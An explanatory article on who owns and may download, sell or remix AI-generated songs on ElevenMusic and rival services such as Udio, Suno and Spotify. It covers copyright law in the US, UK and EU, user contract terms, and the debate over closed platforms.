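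Anyone who wants to rely on their edits to claim authorship should keep the drafts, because a finished audio file does not show who chose the order of the verses. Ben may have to explain years later which parts came from him.

### Why a remix chain is rarely a joint work

Under US law, two or more authors share the copyright in a song only if they intend their contributions to merge into a single work. Each of them generally has to contribute something that copyright could protect. A person who merely tells someone else what the work should look or sound like is not a joint author.

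In a related Supreme Court case, a charity had the idea for a sculpture and commissioned an artist to make it. The Court held that the artist was an author. The appeals court had made clear that detailed suggestions and directions would not make the charity a joint author, though it left open whether other contributions might. Ben's directions to the model were far less detailed. The model is not a person, so it cannot be his joint author, and there is no shared copyright for him to own half of.

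If Ana wrote the original song, she and Chloe could both be authors, but they would still lack the shared intention. Ana finished her song before she heard of Chloe. She may have hoped that people would remix it, but hoping for adaptations is different from writing half a song for someone else to complete. Some courts also require the contributors to have regarded each other as co-authors. Strangers who meet through a Remix button are unlikely to have done so.

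American courts used to recognize joint authorship more readily. In 1955 a federal appeals court treated "Twelfth Street Rag" as a joint work, although a lyricist had added the words years after Euday Bowman composed the tune. Under the 1976 Act, joint authorship depends on what the authors intended when they were writing, so Chloe's words would now normally create a derivative work.

The difference matters because joint authors own the whole song together. Either can grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the other, as long as they share the profits. If Chloe were Ana's joint author, she could release the song and send Ana half the profits, but as the author of an adaptation, she has to get permission first.

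Ana and Chloe can still use ElevenMusic to make a joint work if they both intend from the start to make one song. Ana could compose a melody for Chloe's words and then have the model arrange the song. They would share the copyright in the melody and words, but neither would own the model's arrangement.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Copyright law varies by country, so Ana might have rights in London over a track that anyone can copy in New York. In the UK, when a computer generates a work without a human author, the legal author is the person who makes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work", and protection lasts 50 years.

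Parliament passed this rule in 1988, long before anyone had to choose between a person who types a prompt and a company that trains a model. Ana could argue that she made the arrangements, because the track would not exist without her request. ElevenLabs could argue that it did nearly all the work. The nearest English precedent, *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), concerned pictures that an arcade pool game generated during play. The judge treated the person who devised the game's rules and wrote its software, rather than the player, as the author. That favours ElevenLabs, though a player aiming at a ball has less control over the pictures than Ana has over her song.

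If Ana won the argument, her generated track would be treated much more like the one she wrote herself. Ben would need her permission to adapt the composition, and Chloe might need permission from both Ana and Ben. But UK law also requires a musical work to be original, and courts now look for originality in the author's own creative choices. A work with no human author seems unlikely to pass that test, so the 1988 rule may protect less than it appears to.

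The UK Intellectual Property Office reviewed the rule and kept it in 2022, after finding no case that had applied it to AI and no clear evidence that removing it would help or harm innovation. The government asked about it again in a consultation that opened in December 2024, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. The rule still appears to be in force in late 2026, but building a music business on it would be risky.

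The EU has no equivalent. Its Court of Justice asks whether a work is the author's own intellectual creation, meaning that a person made free and creative choices that show in the result. Ana's four words and Ben's one click would almost certainly fail this test, while Chloe's lyrics would pass. Ben's section-by-section edit would depend on how many of the choices in the finished song were his, much as it would in the United States.

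Most EU governments saw no need to change the EU's test when the Council of the EU surveyed them in 2024. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, they thought AI-generated material could qualify for copyright only if the human input was "significant". A Czech court held the same year that an AI tool cannot be an author. The EU's test appears unchanged in late 2026.

In Europe, Ana may have a stronger claim to the recording than to the composition. UK and EU law give the producer of a sound recording separate rights, even if the recording is not original. These rights are meant to reward whoever organises and pays for the recording. It is unsettled whether they cover generated audio. If they do, the producer could stop others from copying Ana's file even though nobody owns the tune, but Ana would again have to show that she, and not ElevenLabs, was the producer.

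## Since September 2026: what a remixer may keep, download and sell

Most ElevenMusic users are more likely to ask whether they can download their song, put it on Spotify or use it in an advert than to need a court to decide who wrote it. The answers depend on their contract with ElevenLabs, which applies even to songs that copyright does not protect.

ElevenLabs loosened its rules on 11 September 2026, the day it released Music v2.5. In June, it had still described the app's main use as personal music-making and community, and had sent people who needed "commercially usable music" to ElevenCreative. An older ElevenLabs help page lists 10 high-quality WAV downloads a month as a benefit of the Pro plan. Pro subscribers now get 400 a month, and free users get five a day, or about 150 a month. The files are lossless, meaning they keep all the detail of the audio the model generated.

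### Rights from the moment of creation

Under the heading "Your tracks are yours", Mulliner announced that users on either plan have rights in a track as soon as they create it, without having to publish or download it first, and that they keep those rights if they cancel or downgrade. On a natural reading, someone could pay for one month of Pro, make 400 songs, cancel, and keep whatever rights Pro gave them in those songs.

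Mulliner does not cover the opposite case, a free user who upgrades. Under ElevenLabs' music terms for its other products, upgrading extends the new plan's rights to everything already in the account. The app may or may not work the same way, so a free user who wants to sell a song that has become popular should find out before paying for Pro.

The word "rights" is also vague. Rights vary by subscription, so two users can both have rights in their songs even if only one of them may sell those songs. Mulliner referred readers to ElevenMusic's Terms of Use for the details.

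### Which contracts apply to the app

Besides the app's Terms of Use, ElevenLabs has company-wide terms and a separate set for its music model. It updated both on 9 October 2026.

ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026), its general contract, covers any service or mobile app the company makes available, which is broad enough to include ElevenMusic. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have a different version. The contract lists nine supplementary documents, including one for the ElevenReader audiobook app but none for ElevenMusic. The list ends with a catch-all for any other terms that users see inside a service, so ElevenMusic's Terms of Use are probably a supplement too. In that case, the Terms of Use prevail where the two conflict, and the general terms cover anything the Terms of Use leave out. If the Terms of Use are a complete contract, the general terms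 may not apply to the app.

ElevenLabs says its Music Terms apply even when the music model is only a component of another ElevenLabs service, which seems to describe the app. Some of the rules are easy to apply to the app, such as the bans on using artists' names in prompts and on imitating a singer in a way that suggests the singer took part.

The table of commercial rights at the end of the Music Terms covers the plans that ElevenLabs sells to creators and businesses, not those for the ElevenMusic app. The Free plan in the table allows no downloads, whereas the app's free plan allows five a day. Both products also have a plan called Pro. A customer on the ElevenLabs Pro plan may release songs on streaming services, but someone who pays $9.99 a month for ElevenMusic Pro cannot rely on that permission.

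Suppose a free user of the app wants to put a song in an advert for a friend's bakery. The general terms limit free users to non-commercial purposes, but the Music Terms would allow the advert if it credited Eleven Music. Mulliner's announcement makes commercial use depend on the user's ElevenMusic plan. The app's own Terms of Use should take precedence, since they are the most specific.

### Four kinds of track

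| | Download | Commercial use | Release elsewhere | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own song, Free plan | Five a day | Depends on the plan, under the Terms of Use | The user can take the file elsewhere, within the plan's rights | Governed by the Terms of Use |
| Own song, Pro plan | 400 a month | Depends on the plan, under the Terms of Use | Same as above | Governed by the Terms of Use |
| Remix of another user's track | Blocked | Royalties inside the app, if the remixer qualifies | No file to release | No credit to the source artist announced |
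| Adaptation of the user's own upload | Probably the same as for an own song | As for an own song, if the user holds the rights in the upload | As for an own song, on the same condition | Governed by the Terms of Use |

A user who can download a song might not be allowed to sell it. White wrote in November that ElevenMusic users can download their tracks and "take them elsewhere", without distinguishing between the plans. Before releasing a song, a free user should check whether the Terms of Use require a credit to ElevenMusic and whether they limit streaming release to songs made on Pro.

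The last row covers someone like Dan if he sings his ballad at home, uploads the recording and has the model add a band. He keeps his rights in the recording because it is his input. ElevenLabs blocks downloads of tracks that reference *other* artists' songs, so he should be able to download the result.

If Dan uploads himself singing a friend's song, the app's check for matching recordings may not catch it. But under the general terms, Dan promises that he has all the rights he needs in whatever he uploads, so he could have a working download button and still be breaking his contract.

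### "As between you and ElevenLabs"

The general terms repeat the promise from the 2025 European terms that users keep all rights in their output "as between you and ElevenLabs". If Dan and ElevenLabs both claimed ownership of his ballad, Dan would win, but the phrase would not help him against anyone else.

Dan also gives ElevenLabs a licence to copy, adapt, publish and perform his songs. ElevenLabs can use it to run its services, improve them and develop new ones. The conditions are generous to the company:

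- The licence is perpetual and irrevocable, so Dan cannot end it by closing his account.
- ElevenLabs can sublicense it, which means passing the permission on to another company or to other users.
- It is royalty-free. Any money Dan receives has to come from a separate scheme, such as the app's royalties.
- It is non-exclusive, so Dan can license the song to other people as well.

A streaming service needs permission to copy and perform a song in order to play it, but it does not need a permanent right to use the song in products that do not exist yet. The licence could also cause trouble if a record label wanted to buy exclusive rights in the ballad, since Dan could not take back the rights ElevenLabs already has.

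If Dan sings on the track, the licence covers his voice too. ElevenLabs promises not to commercialise a voice "on a standalone basis" without permission, but it can still use the voice as part of the song.

Users can tell ElevenLabs to stop training its models on their content, though this doesn't undo earlier training. Under the general terms, the setting for this is in the user's ElevenLabs account. According to White, ElevenMusic doesn't require such an account, so users without one would need an equivalent setting in the app.

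Another clause in the general terms denies users any right in what the software generates for somebody else. ElevenLabs apparently wrote it for people who happen to get similar results from similar prompts. Read literally, it also applies to Carla's reggae remix of Dan's ballad, because the software generated the remix for her, so Dan would have no contractual claim to it. If he had written the tune himself, how the clause would affect his copyright is less clear.

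### Why remixes have the strictest rules

The reggae version belongs to Carla in the same limited sense that the ballad belongs to Dan. She can publish it on ElevenMusic and, according to ElevenLabs, earn from it. But she cannot download it, even though Mulliner wrote in the same announcement that "every track you make is yours to download and keep".

ElevenLabs gave its reason in a heading, "Protecting the original creator". If Carla could download the remix, she could release it on Spotify under her own name and collect royalties from people who had never heard of Dan. Dan is more likely to benefit if the remix stays in the app. ElevenLabs said in June that users earn when others "listen to or remix" their work, but gave no rate for remixes.

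The company probably has a legal reason as well. When Carla remixes a song that Dan wrote and sang, she needs his permission, which she gets through the licence he gave ElevenLabs. That licence is for running and developing ElevenLabs' services, so it clearly covers a Remix button. It is much less clear that it covers Carla selling the remix on Spotify, and ElevenLabs cannot give her a permission that Dan never gave the company.

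This reasoning fails when the model generated Dan's whole song from a prompt, because he probably has no copyright for anyone to license. ElevenLabs could let Carla take that remix wherever she liked. With a single rule for all remixes, the company doesn't have to work out which songs have human authors, and popular remixes stay on a service that needs listeners. ElevenLabs is similarly cautious on the Music Marketplace, where a remix keeps the limits of the track it came from.

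If the aim is to protect Dan, the rule is broader than it needs to be. He might be happy for Carla to release the reggae version, perhaps for half the money, but Mulliner mentions no exception for remixers who have the artist's consent. A setting that let each artist allow or refuse downloads would protect those who object without restricting everyone else. For now, Dan's best option is probably to make a reggae version of his own ballad and download that, because it would not reference another artist's song.

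The block also seems to depend on how a track was made, not how it sounds. Carla's remix is still a remix even if it keeps only the mood of the ballad. But another user who happens to get something close to Dan's tune by typing a prompt can download it.

### If Carla takes the remix out anyway

Carla could record the remix while it plays, but that wouldn't give her permission to use the recording. Under the general terms, users may use output outside a service if ElevenLabs has enabled downloads. ElevenLabs could suspend her account for breaking the rules.

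Dan could do much less. The general terms are a contract between each user and ElevenLabs, and they expressly give no one else the right to enforce them, so Dan cannot sue Carla for breaking a promise she made to the company. He could sue for infringement if he owned a copyright in the ballad, but he probably doesn't if the model generated it. Without a copyright, he would depend on ElevenLabs to act, and the company disclaims any duty to monitor what users do.

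The "original creator's" main protection is the lack of a download button. That will stop most people, since few listeners will bother to record a remix in order to sell it, but it won't stop anyone determined to do so.

### Saving to SoundCloud

ElevenMusic has a button that saves tracks to SoundCloud, a streaming service where musicians upload their own work, so users don't have to download an original song and upload it there themselves. The song may then reach listeners outside ElevenMusic. Using the button grants no additional rights, so a user who isn't allowed to release a song commercially still can't do so after saving it to SoundCloud.

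White does not say whether the button works on remixes. It would be odd if it did, because Carla could then publish the reggae version outside the app and the download block would achieve very little.

Even if the button worked, SoundCloud's *Best practices for creating and uploading a remix* would require Carla to get permission from the original creator and any other relevant rights holder. SoundCloud warns that the artist's consent may not be enough if a record company holds rights in the track.

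This is stricter than copyright law in one respect. Suppose the model generated Dan's ballad from six words, and nobody owns it. Carla would need no copyright permission to adapt it, but on a plain reading SoundCloud would still expect her to ask Dan, because he created the track she started from. His agreement to ElevenMusic's terms may not count as permission, because he was allowing ElevenLabs to offer remixes on its own service, not allowing Carla to publish one on another.

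### If Dan deletes the ballad

The general terms contain no rule for what happens to remixes if Dan later deletes the ballad. Neither he nor Carla could insist that her version stay up or come down. ElevenLabs could probably leave it up, because Dan's licence to the company is irrevocable. The company could also remove her version, since it reserves the right to remove any content for any reason, with or without notice.

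The position changes if Dan had no right to publish the song. If he copied the chorus from a songwriter named Hana, he could not license it, so ElevenLabs never had permission to offer it for remixing. Hana could send the company a copyright complaint against both tracks, and Carla could not rely on Dan's licence to defend hers. ElevenLabs also closes the accounts of repeat infringers when it considers this appropriate. Someone who remixes dozens of strangers' songs is at particular risk, because any of those songs may contain copied material.

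ElevenLabs can end a service at any time, and its general terms make users responsible for exporting anything they want to keep before their access ends. Someone with 400 original songs could download them all in a month, but Carla has no button for exporting her remixes and would lose them if the company closed ElevenMusic. She would keep the rights Mulliner promised even if she cancelled her subscription, but she might have no recording left to use them on.

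### Who pays if something goes wrong

Suppose Hana goes further and sues ElevenLabs over Carla's remix. Under the general terms, Carla has to cover the company's losses from claims about her content, including its lawyers' fees, as far as the law allows. ElevenLabs controls the defence and decides whether to settle. Carla may never have heard Hana's song, but the clause has no exception for remixers who acted in good faith.

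ElevenLabs accepts much less responsibility in return. It provides its services "as is" and does not guarantee that the music is free of other people's rights. If the company harms Carla, it owes her at most $100 or what she paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. If she paid monthly for a year of ElevenMusic Pro, the limit would be $119.88. On the annual plan, which costs $95.90, it would be $100, the same as for a free user. There is no such limit on what Carla might owe ElevenLabs.

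She could try to recover her losses from Dan, since the stolen chorus was his fault. Her contract does not help with that either, because ElevenLabs leaves dealings over other people's content to the people involved. A company is unlikely to pursue a hobbyist for its legal bills over a reggae remix with 200 plays, but a remixer earning substantial money would have more reason to worry.

Users outside Europe who have a dispute with ElevenLabs must first write to the company and allow 30 days for a settlement. After that, most disputes go to a private arbitrator rather than a judge or jury. Small claims can go to small claims court, and disputes purely about intellectual property can go to the ordinary courts. If Dan thought the company had underpaid him by $40, he could use small claims court, but for a larger sum in royalties he would probably have to go to arbitration.

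Users can opt out of arbitration by email or certified mail, but only within 30 days of first accepting the terms. Those who don't also give up the right to join a class action, in which many people sue together. This matters because a musician's lost royalties may be too small to justify a separate case. If one law firm, or several acting together, files 100 or more similar claims within 30 days, an arbitrator hears them in batches of 100.

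Arbitration documents are confidential, so if Dan used arbitration to make ElevenLabs explain how it calculated his royalties, he could not show Carla the explanation.

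## Universal's separate remix platform and other licensed alternatives

On 10 September 2026, a day before it loosened ElevenMusic's download rules, ElevenLabs announced a multi-year deal with Universal Music Group, its first with a major record company. Under the deal, ElevenLabs will launch a new platform where fans can remix songs by artists and songwriters who choose to take part. Fans will also be able to make mashups, which combine several songs, and "personalized vocal experiences". The companies have not explained that last phrase, which could mean a star's synthetic voice singing a fan's name or the fan's own voice on a hit song.

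Staniszewski promised that artists and songwriters would be "fairly compensated", but the announcement gave no rates. The Next Web's *ElevenLabs signs its first major-label deal* noted that the announcement also named no artists or launch date, and asked who would own a fan's remix and whether the fan could upload it to a streaming service. ElevenLabs described the platform in September as "in development", and it appears not to have launched by early December.

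Angelo saw the deal as part of a wider shift by record companies from suing AI firms to selling to them. Voices may be another reason for the deal. In 2023 Universal had to get an AI fake of two of its artists taken off streaming services, and The Next Web pointed out that it is now licensing vocal work to a voice-cloning company. ElevenLabs has faced claims that it used people's voices without permission. It settled a lawsuit by two voice actors in November 2025, and another was ongoing in September, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs’s $11B valuation is more than twice the size of Suno’s*.

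### Why famous songs needed a second product

ElevenLabs has not said why it is building a separate platform, but the rights in a hit song suggest several reasons.

On ElevenMusic, the user who publishes a track permits others to remix it under standard terms, which also give ElevenLabs a permanent, royalty-free licence. A record company is unlikely to accept those terms for a hit, and it may not be able to license the song on its own. If a fan wanted to make a reggae version of a Universal singer's hit, for example, Universal might own the recording while another publisher controlled half of the composition. The singer may also want a say in how fans use a well-known voice.

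The licences ElevenLabs already had for training its model do not solve this. Kobalt told its songwriters that outputs would contain no existing lyrics or identifiable soundalikes, but a remix of a hit is only worth making if people can recognise the song.

ElevenMusic's safeguards would also make it hard to remix famous songs. The app rejects uploads that match other people's recordings, and ElevenLabs bans artists' names from music prompts. A platform for famous songs instead has to identify the song Carla wants, check that everyone involved has agreed, and record whom to pay.

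In the Universal announcement, ElevenLabs called ElevenMusic an app for "generating and editing original songs". It didn't mention remixing, which had been the centre of the app's launch in April.

### Udio gives up downloads

Universal had made a similar deal a year earlier with Udio, one of the song generators it was suing. In late October 2025 the two companies settled the case and announced a 2026 subscription service for people to "customize, stream and share music responsibly, on the Udio platform" (Universal Music Group, 2025). In *A New Era of Music*, Udio's chief executive, Sanchez, promised that users could put a favourite song in a new genre, make mashups and create music in a participating artist's voice, with each artist setting the permissions.

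Udio stopped letting users download songs the day Sanchez announced the deal, even songs that had nothing to do with Universal's artists. Sanchez wrote, "I hate eliminating functionality for our users", and gave subscribers extra credits to make songs. Many users were still unhappy, according to heise online's *AI Music*.

Udio had become what the music industry calls a walled garden, a closed platform where people can play songs but not download them. In July 2026 it added copy protection to its streams, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform*. This protection encrypts the audio so that only approved players can decode it. It prevents copying more effectively than ElevenMusic's missing download button, but people can still record the music from a speaker with a microphone.

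Warner Music Group has also settled with Udio and licensed its recordings and compositions for the new service, according to Music Week's *Warner Music Group signs AI licensing agreement with Udio*. Sony was still suing Udio in September. The new service is due in 2026 but appears not to have launched by early December.

### Believe and TuneCore block songs from unlicensed services

Believe and TuneCore, which it owns, are distributors, companies that deliver musicians' songs to Spotify, Apple Music and other streaming services. Many musicians without a label use TuneCore. Believe announced its licence with ElevenLabs on 30 April 2026 and said the same day that both companies would refuse AI-generated tracks from unlicensed platforms, Music Business Worldwide reported.

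This policy depends on which company's software made a song, not on what the song sounds like or how much of it a person wrote. The policy blocks a song with carefully written lyrics if an unlicensed model sings them, but should allow one that someone made by typing six words into ElevenMusic. It also gives AI companies a reason to buy a licence from Believe. Enforcing it will be difficult, because a finished audio file does not always show which model generated it.

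### Deezer and Spotify build remixing into streaming

Deezer's Remix Lab, launched in France in June 2026, lets listeners change a song's tempo, add reverb or shift its genre with conventional audio tools rather than generative AI. According to Constantin, it works only on the pages of selected artists, and only if they and the other rights holders have explicitly agreed. Deezer appears not to have announced an expansion beyond France.

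Spotify's plans are more ambitious. In May it signed licences with Universal for an AI tool that will let paying subscribers make covers and remixes. They will pay extra for the tool, but all Spotify users will be able to play the results, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal*. A fan could turn a folk song into a dance track, or make it sound as if a different artist is covering it. Imitating a singer presumably requires that singer's consent as well as that of the song's owners.

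Merlin, Kobalt and Believe have since signed up. In late October Spotify was still negotiating with Sony and Warner, though co-chief executive Gustav Söderström had said the company could launch the tool without signing every major label. Spotify may unveil it around the Grammy Awards on 7 February 2027, but Music Business Worldwide, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that neither the timing nor the price was final.

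Artists decide for themselves whether to take part, even after their label has signed a deal. Believe first asks artists whether they want to hear about AI programmes at all, then lets them decide separately about Spotify's, according to Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026). Current stars have reportedly been harder to persuade than some veteran acts. This makes sense, since a singer whose hits are 30 years old has more to gain from new versions and less new music that those versions could compete with.

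### Suno licenses the training but not the hits

Suno released its v6 models on 9 September 2026, the day before the Universal announcement. It developed them with the music companies Warner, BMG and Believe, and agreed in its settlement with Warner to retire all its earlier models (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*).

Suno users can remix each other's songs, much as ElevenMusic users can, but the licences do not let them remix Warner's hits. Suno still blocks prompts that ask for a song in the likeness of a known artist or an existing song, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026).

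Universal and Sony did not take part, and Suno has said that v6's training data contains none of their recordings. This may help Suno with v6, but the two companies' lawsuit, filed in Boston in June 2024, concerns earlier training, and both were still suing in September. A German court has also found that Suno infringed copyright.

### What a remixer and an artist get from each service

The table leaves out Believe and TuneCore, which distribute songs but have no remix tool of their own.

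| Service, and its state in December 2026 | Who consents | What people may change | Can the result leave? | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenMusic (running) | Users, by publishing a track | Genre, tempo, arrangement and anything else they can describe | Original songs can, remixes cannot | The remixer, if eligible; any share for the source artist is undisclosed |
| ElevenLabs and Universal (in development) | Artists and songwriters who opt in | Remixes, mashups, new interpretations, vocals | Undisclosed | Artists and songwriters, at undisclosed rates |
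| Udio (old product running, new service awaited) | Artists, who set permissions | Genre, style, voice, mashups | No | Artists and songwriters, at undisclosed rates |
| Deezer Remix Lab (launched in France) | Artists and rights holders | Tempo, reverb, genre, without AI | No export announced | Original artists, for every stream |
| Spotify (planned for early 2027) | Artists, even if their label has signed | Covers and remixes | No export announced | Original artists and songwriters; the split is undisclosed |
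| Suno v6 (running) | Users, who can switch remixing off | Other users' songs, but not known hits | Songs can, up to a download limit | Licensed rights holders, at undisclosed rates |

Carla can use ElevenMusic today for free and might eventually earn something from her remixes, but she can only remix songs that other users have published. On Spotify she could remix songs her friends already know and share them with a huge audience, but she would pay a monthly fee and the royalties would go to the original artists. A hobbyist may not mind, but someone who hopes to make money from remixing has little reason to choose Spotify.

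For an artist like Dan, Spotify's plan looks better than what ElevenMusic has announced. Each remix would link back to his song, and plays of the remix would count towards the original on Spotify's charts. He could also decline to take part, and if he released his music through TuneCore, he might not need a record deal to join.

Söderström told investors that a fan's remix "increases the share of the streaming pool" that the artist gets. Remixes can't do this for every artist at once, because the shares add up to 100%. In the invented example used earlier for ElevenMusic, Dan earned $50 from 10,000 of two million streams. If remixes doubled everybody's streams and the pool stayed the same, he would have 20,000 out of four million and still earn $50. An equally popular singer who had refused remixes would fall to $25.

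So if remixing becomes popular, artists may lose money by refusing it, even though nobody forces them to agree. The monthly fee for Spotify's tool could prevent this if enough of it goes into the pool, but Spotify has not announced how it will divide the fee.

### Should people be able to take their remixes elsewhere?

Universal is the main advocate of closed platforms. Its chief digital officer, Michael Nash, argues that without them, people will use artists' music and names to make derivatives and then "compete with the artist on other platforms", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Inside the UMG-backed patent portfolio targeting AI music derivatives*. A fan could make a dance version of a ballad in the singer's own voice, release it on Apple Music and collect royalties that might otherwise have gone to the singer.

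A closed platform also makes payment and control easier. As long as a remix stays on the service where it was made, the company knows which song it came from and can count every play. If the singer withdraws consent, the company can delete the remix. Once copies are on other services, the singer has to find each one and ask for its removal.

Suno has argued the other side most prominently. In February 2026 its chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, a former major-label executive, published an essay called "Open studios, not walled gardens". He wanted people to be able to create and download music within a licensed system, according to Music In Africa's *AI music firms, major labels clash over ‘Walled Garden’ model*. The Trichordist, an artists' rights blog, replied in *Say No to Suno* that gardeners build walls to keep out animals "seeking a free lunch".

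Warner has licensed music to both kinds of service. Its deal with Suno still allows downloads, but in limited numbers. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, defends the deal and expects "creation-based" revenue to grow, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). He has a financial interest in this view, as Warner reportedly received shares in Suno. Universal has a financial interest in the opposite view, because exported AI songs compete with its catalogue, and Suno charges people who want songs they can keep.

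The two sides are partly talking about different music. Nash's argument is strong for a remix of a famous song, which attracts listeners because of someone else's work, but much weaker for a birthday song about somebody's cat. Keeping the birthday song inside Udio does not protect any particular singer, and its creator loses it if Udio closes.

Universal could answer that the model learned to write the cat song from recordings by Universal's artists. That is a reason to pay for training, but a licence can require payment without confining the songs to a platform. Universal could also object that millions of cheaply made songs take streams from musicians even if none of them is a copy. Suno's download limit might reduce that loss if it is low enough.

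ElevenMusic's download rules already make roughly this distinction, but crudely, because a source track on ElevenMusic may be as far from a famous song as the one about the cat.

Some AI musicians think the dispute matters less than it seems. In *What If We're Wrong About Suno?*, Zinstrel argued that a closed Suno would change little because AI musicians already listen mostly to each other, often at live-streamed parties. But Zinstrel also found that only about 4% of the new releases people submitted to the blog linked directly to Suno, which suggests that most of these musicians want their songs available outside it.

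However, they now gain less by leaving. YouTube has decided to stop paying subscription royalties for fully AI-made songs, regardless of which platform people used to make them. Wilson (2026) reports in *Suno users slam the music app's 'audacity' after it supports YouTube's ban* that some Suno users threatened to quit when the company said in December that it supported the ban "in spirit". They could still download their songs and upload them to YouTube, but they would earn less there than a human band with the same number of plays.
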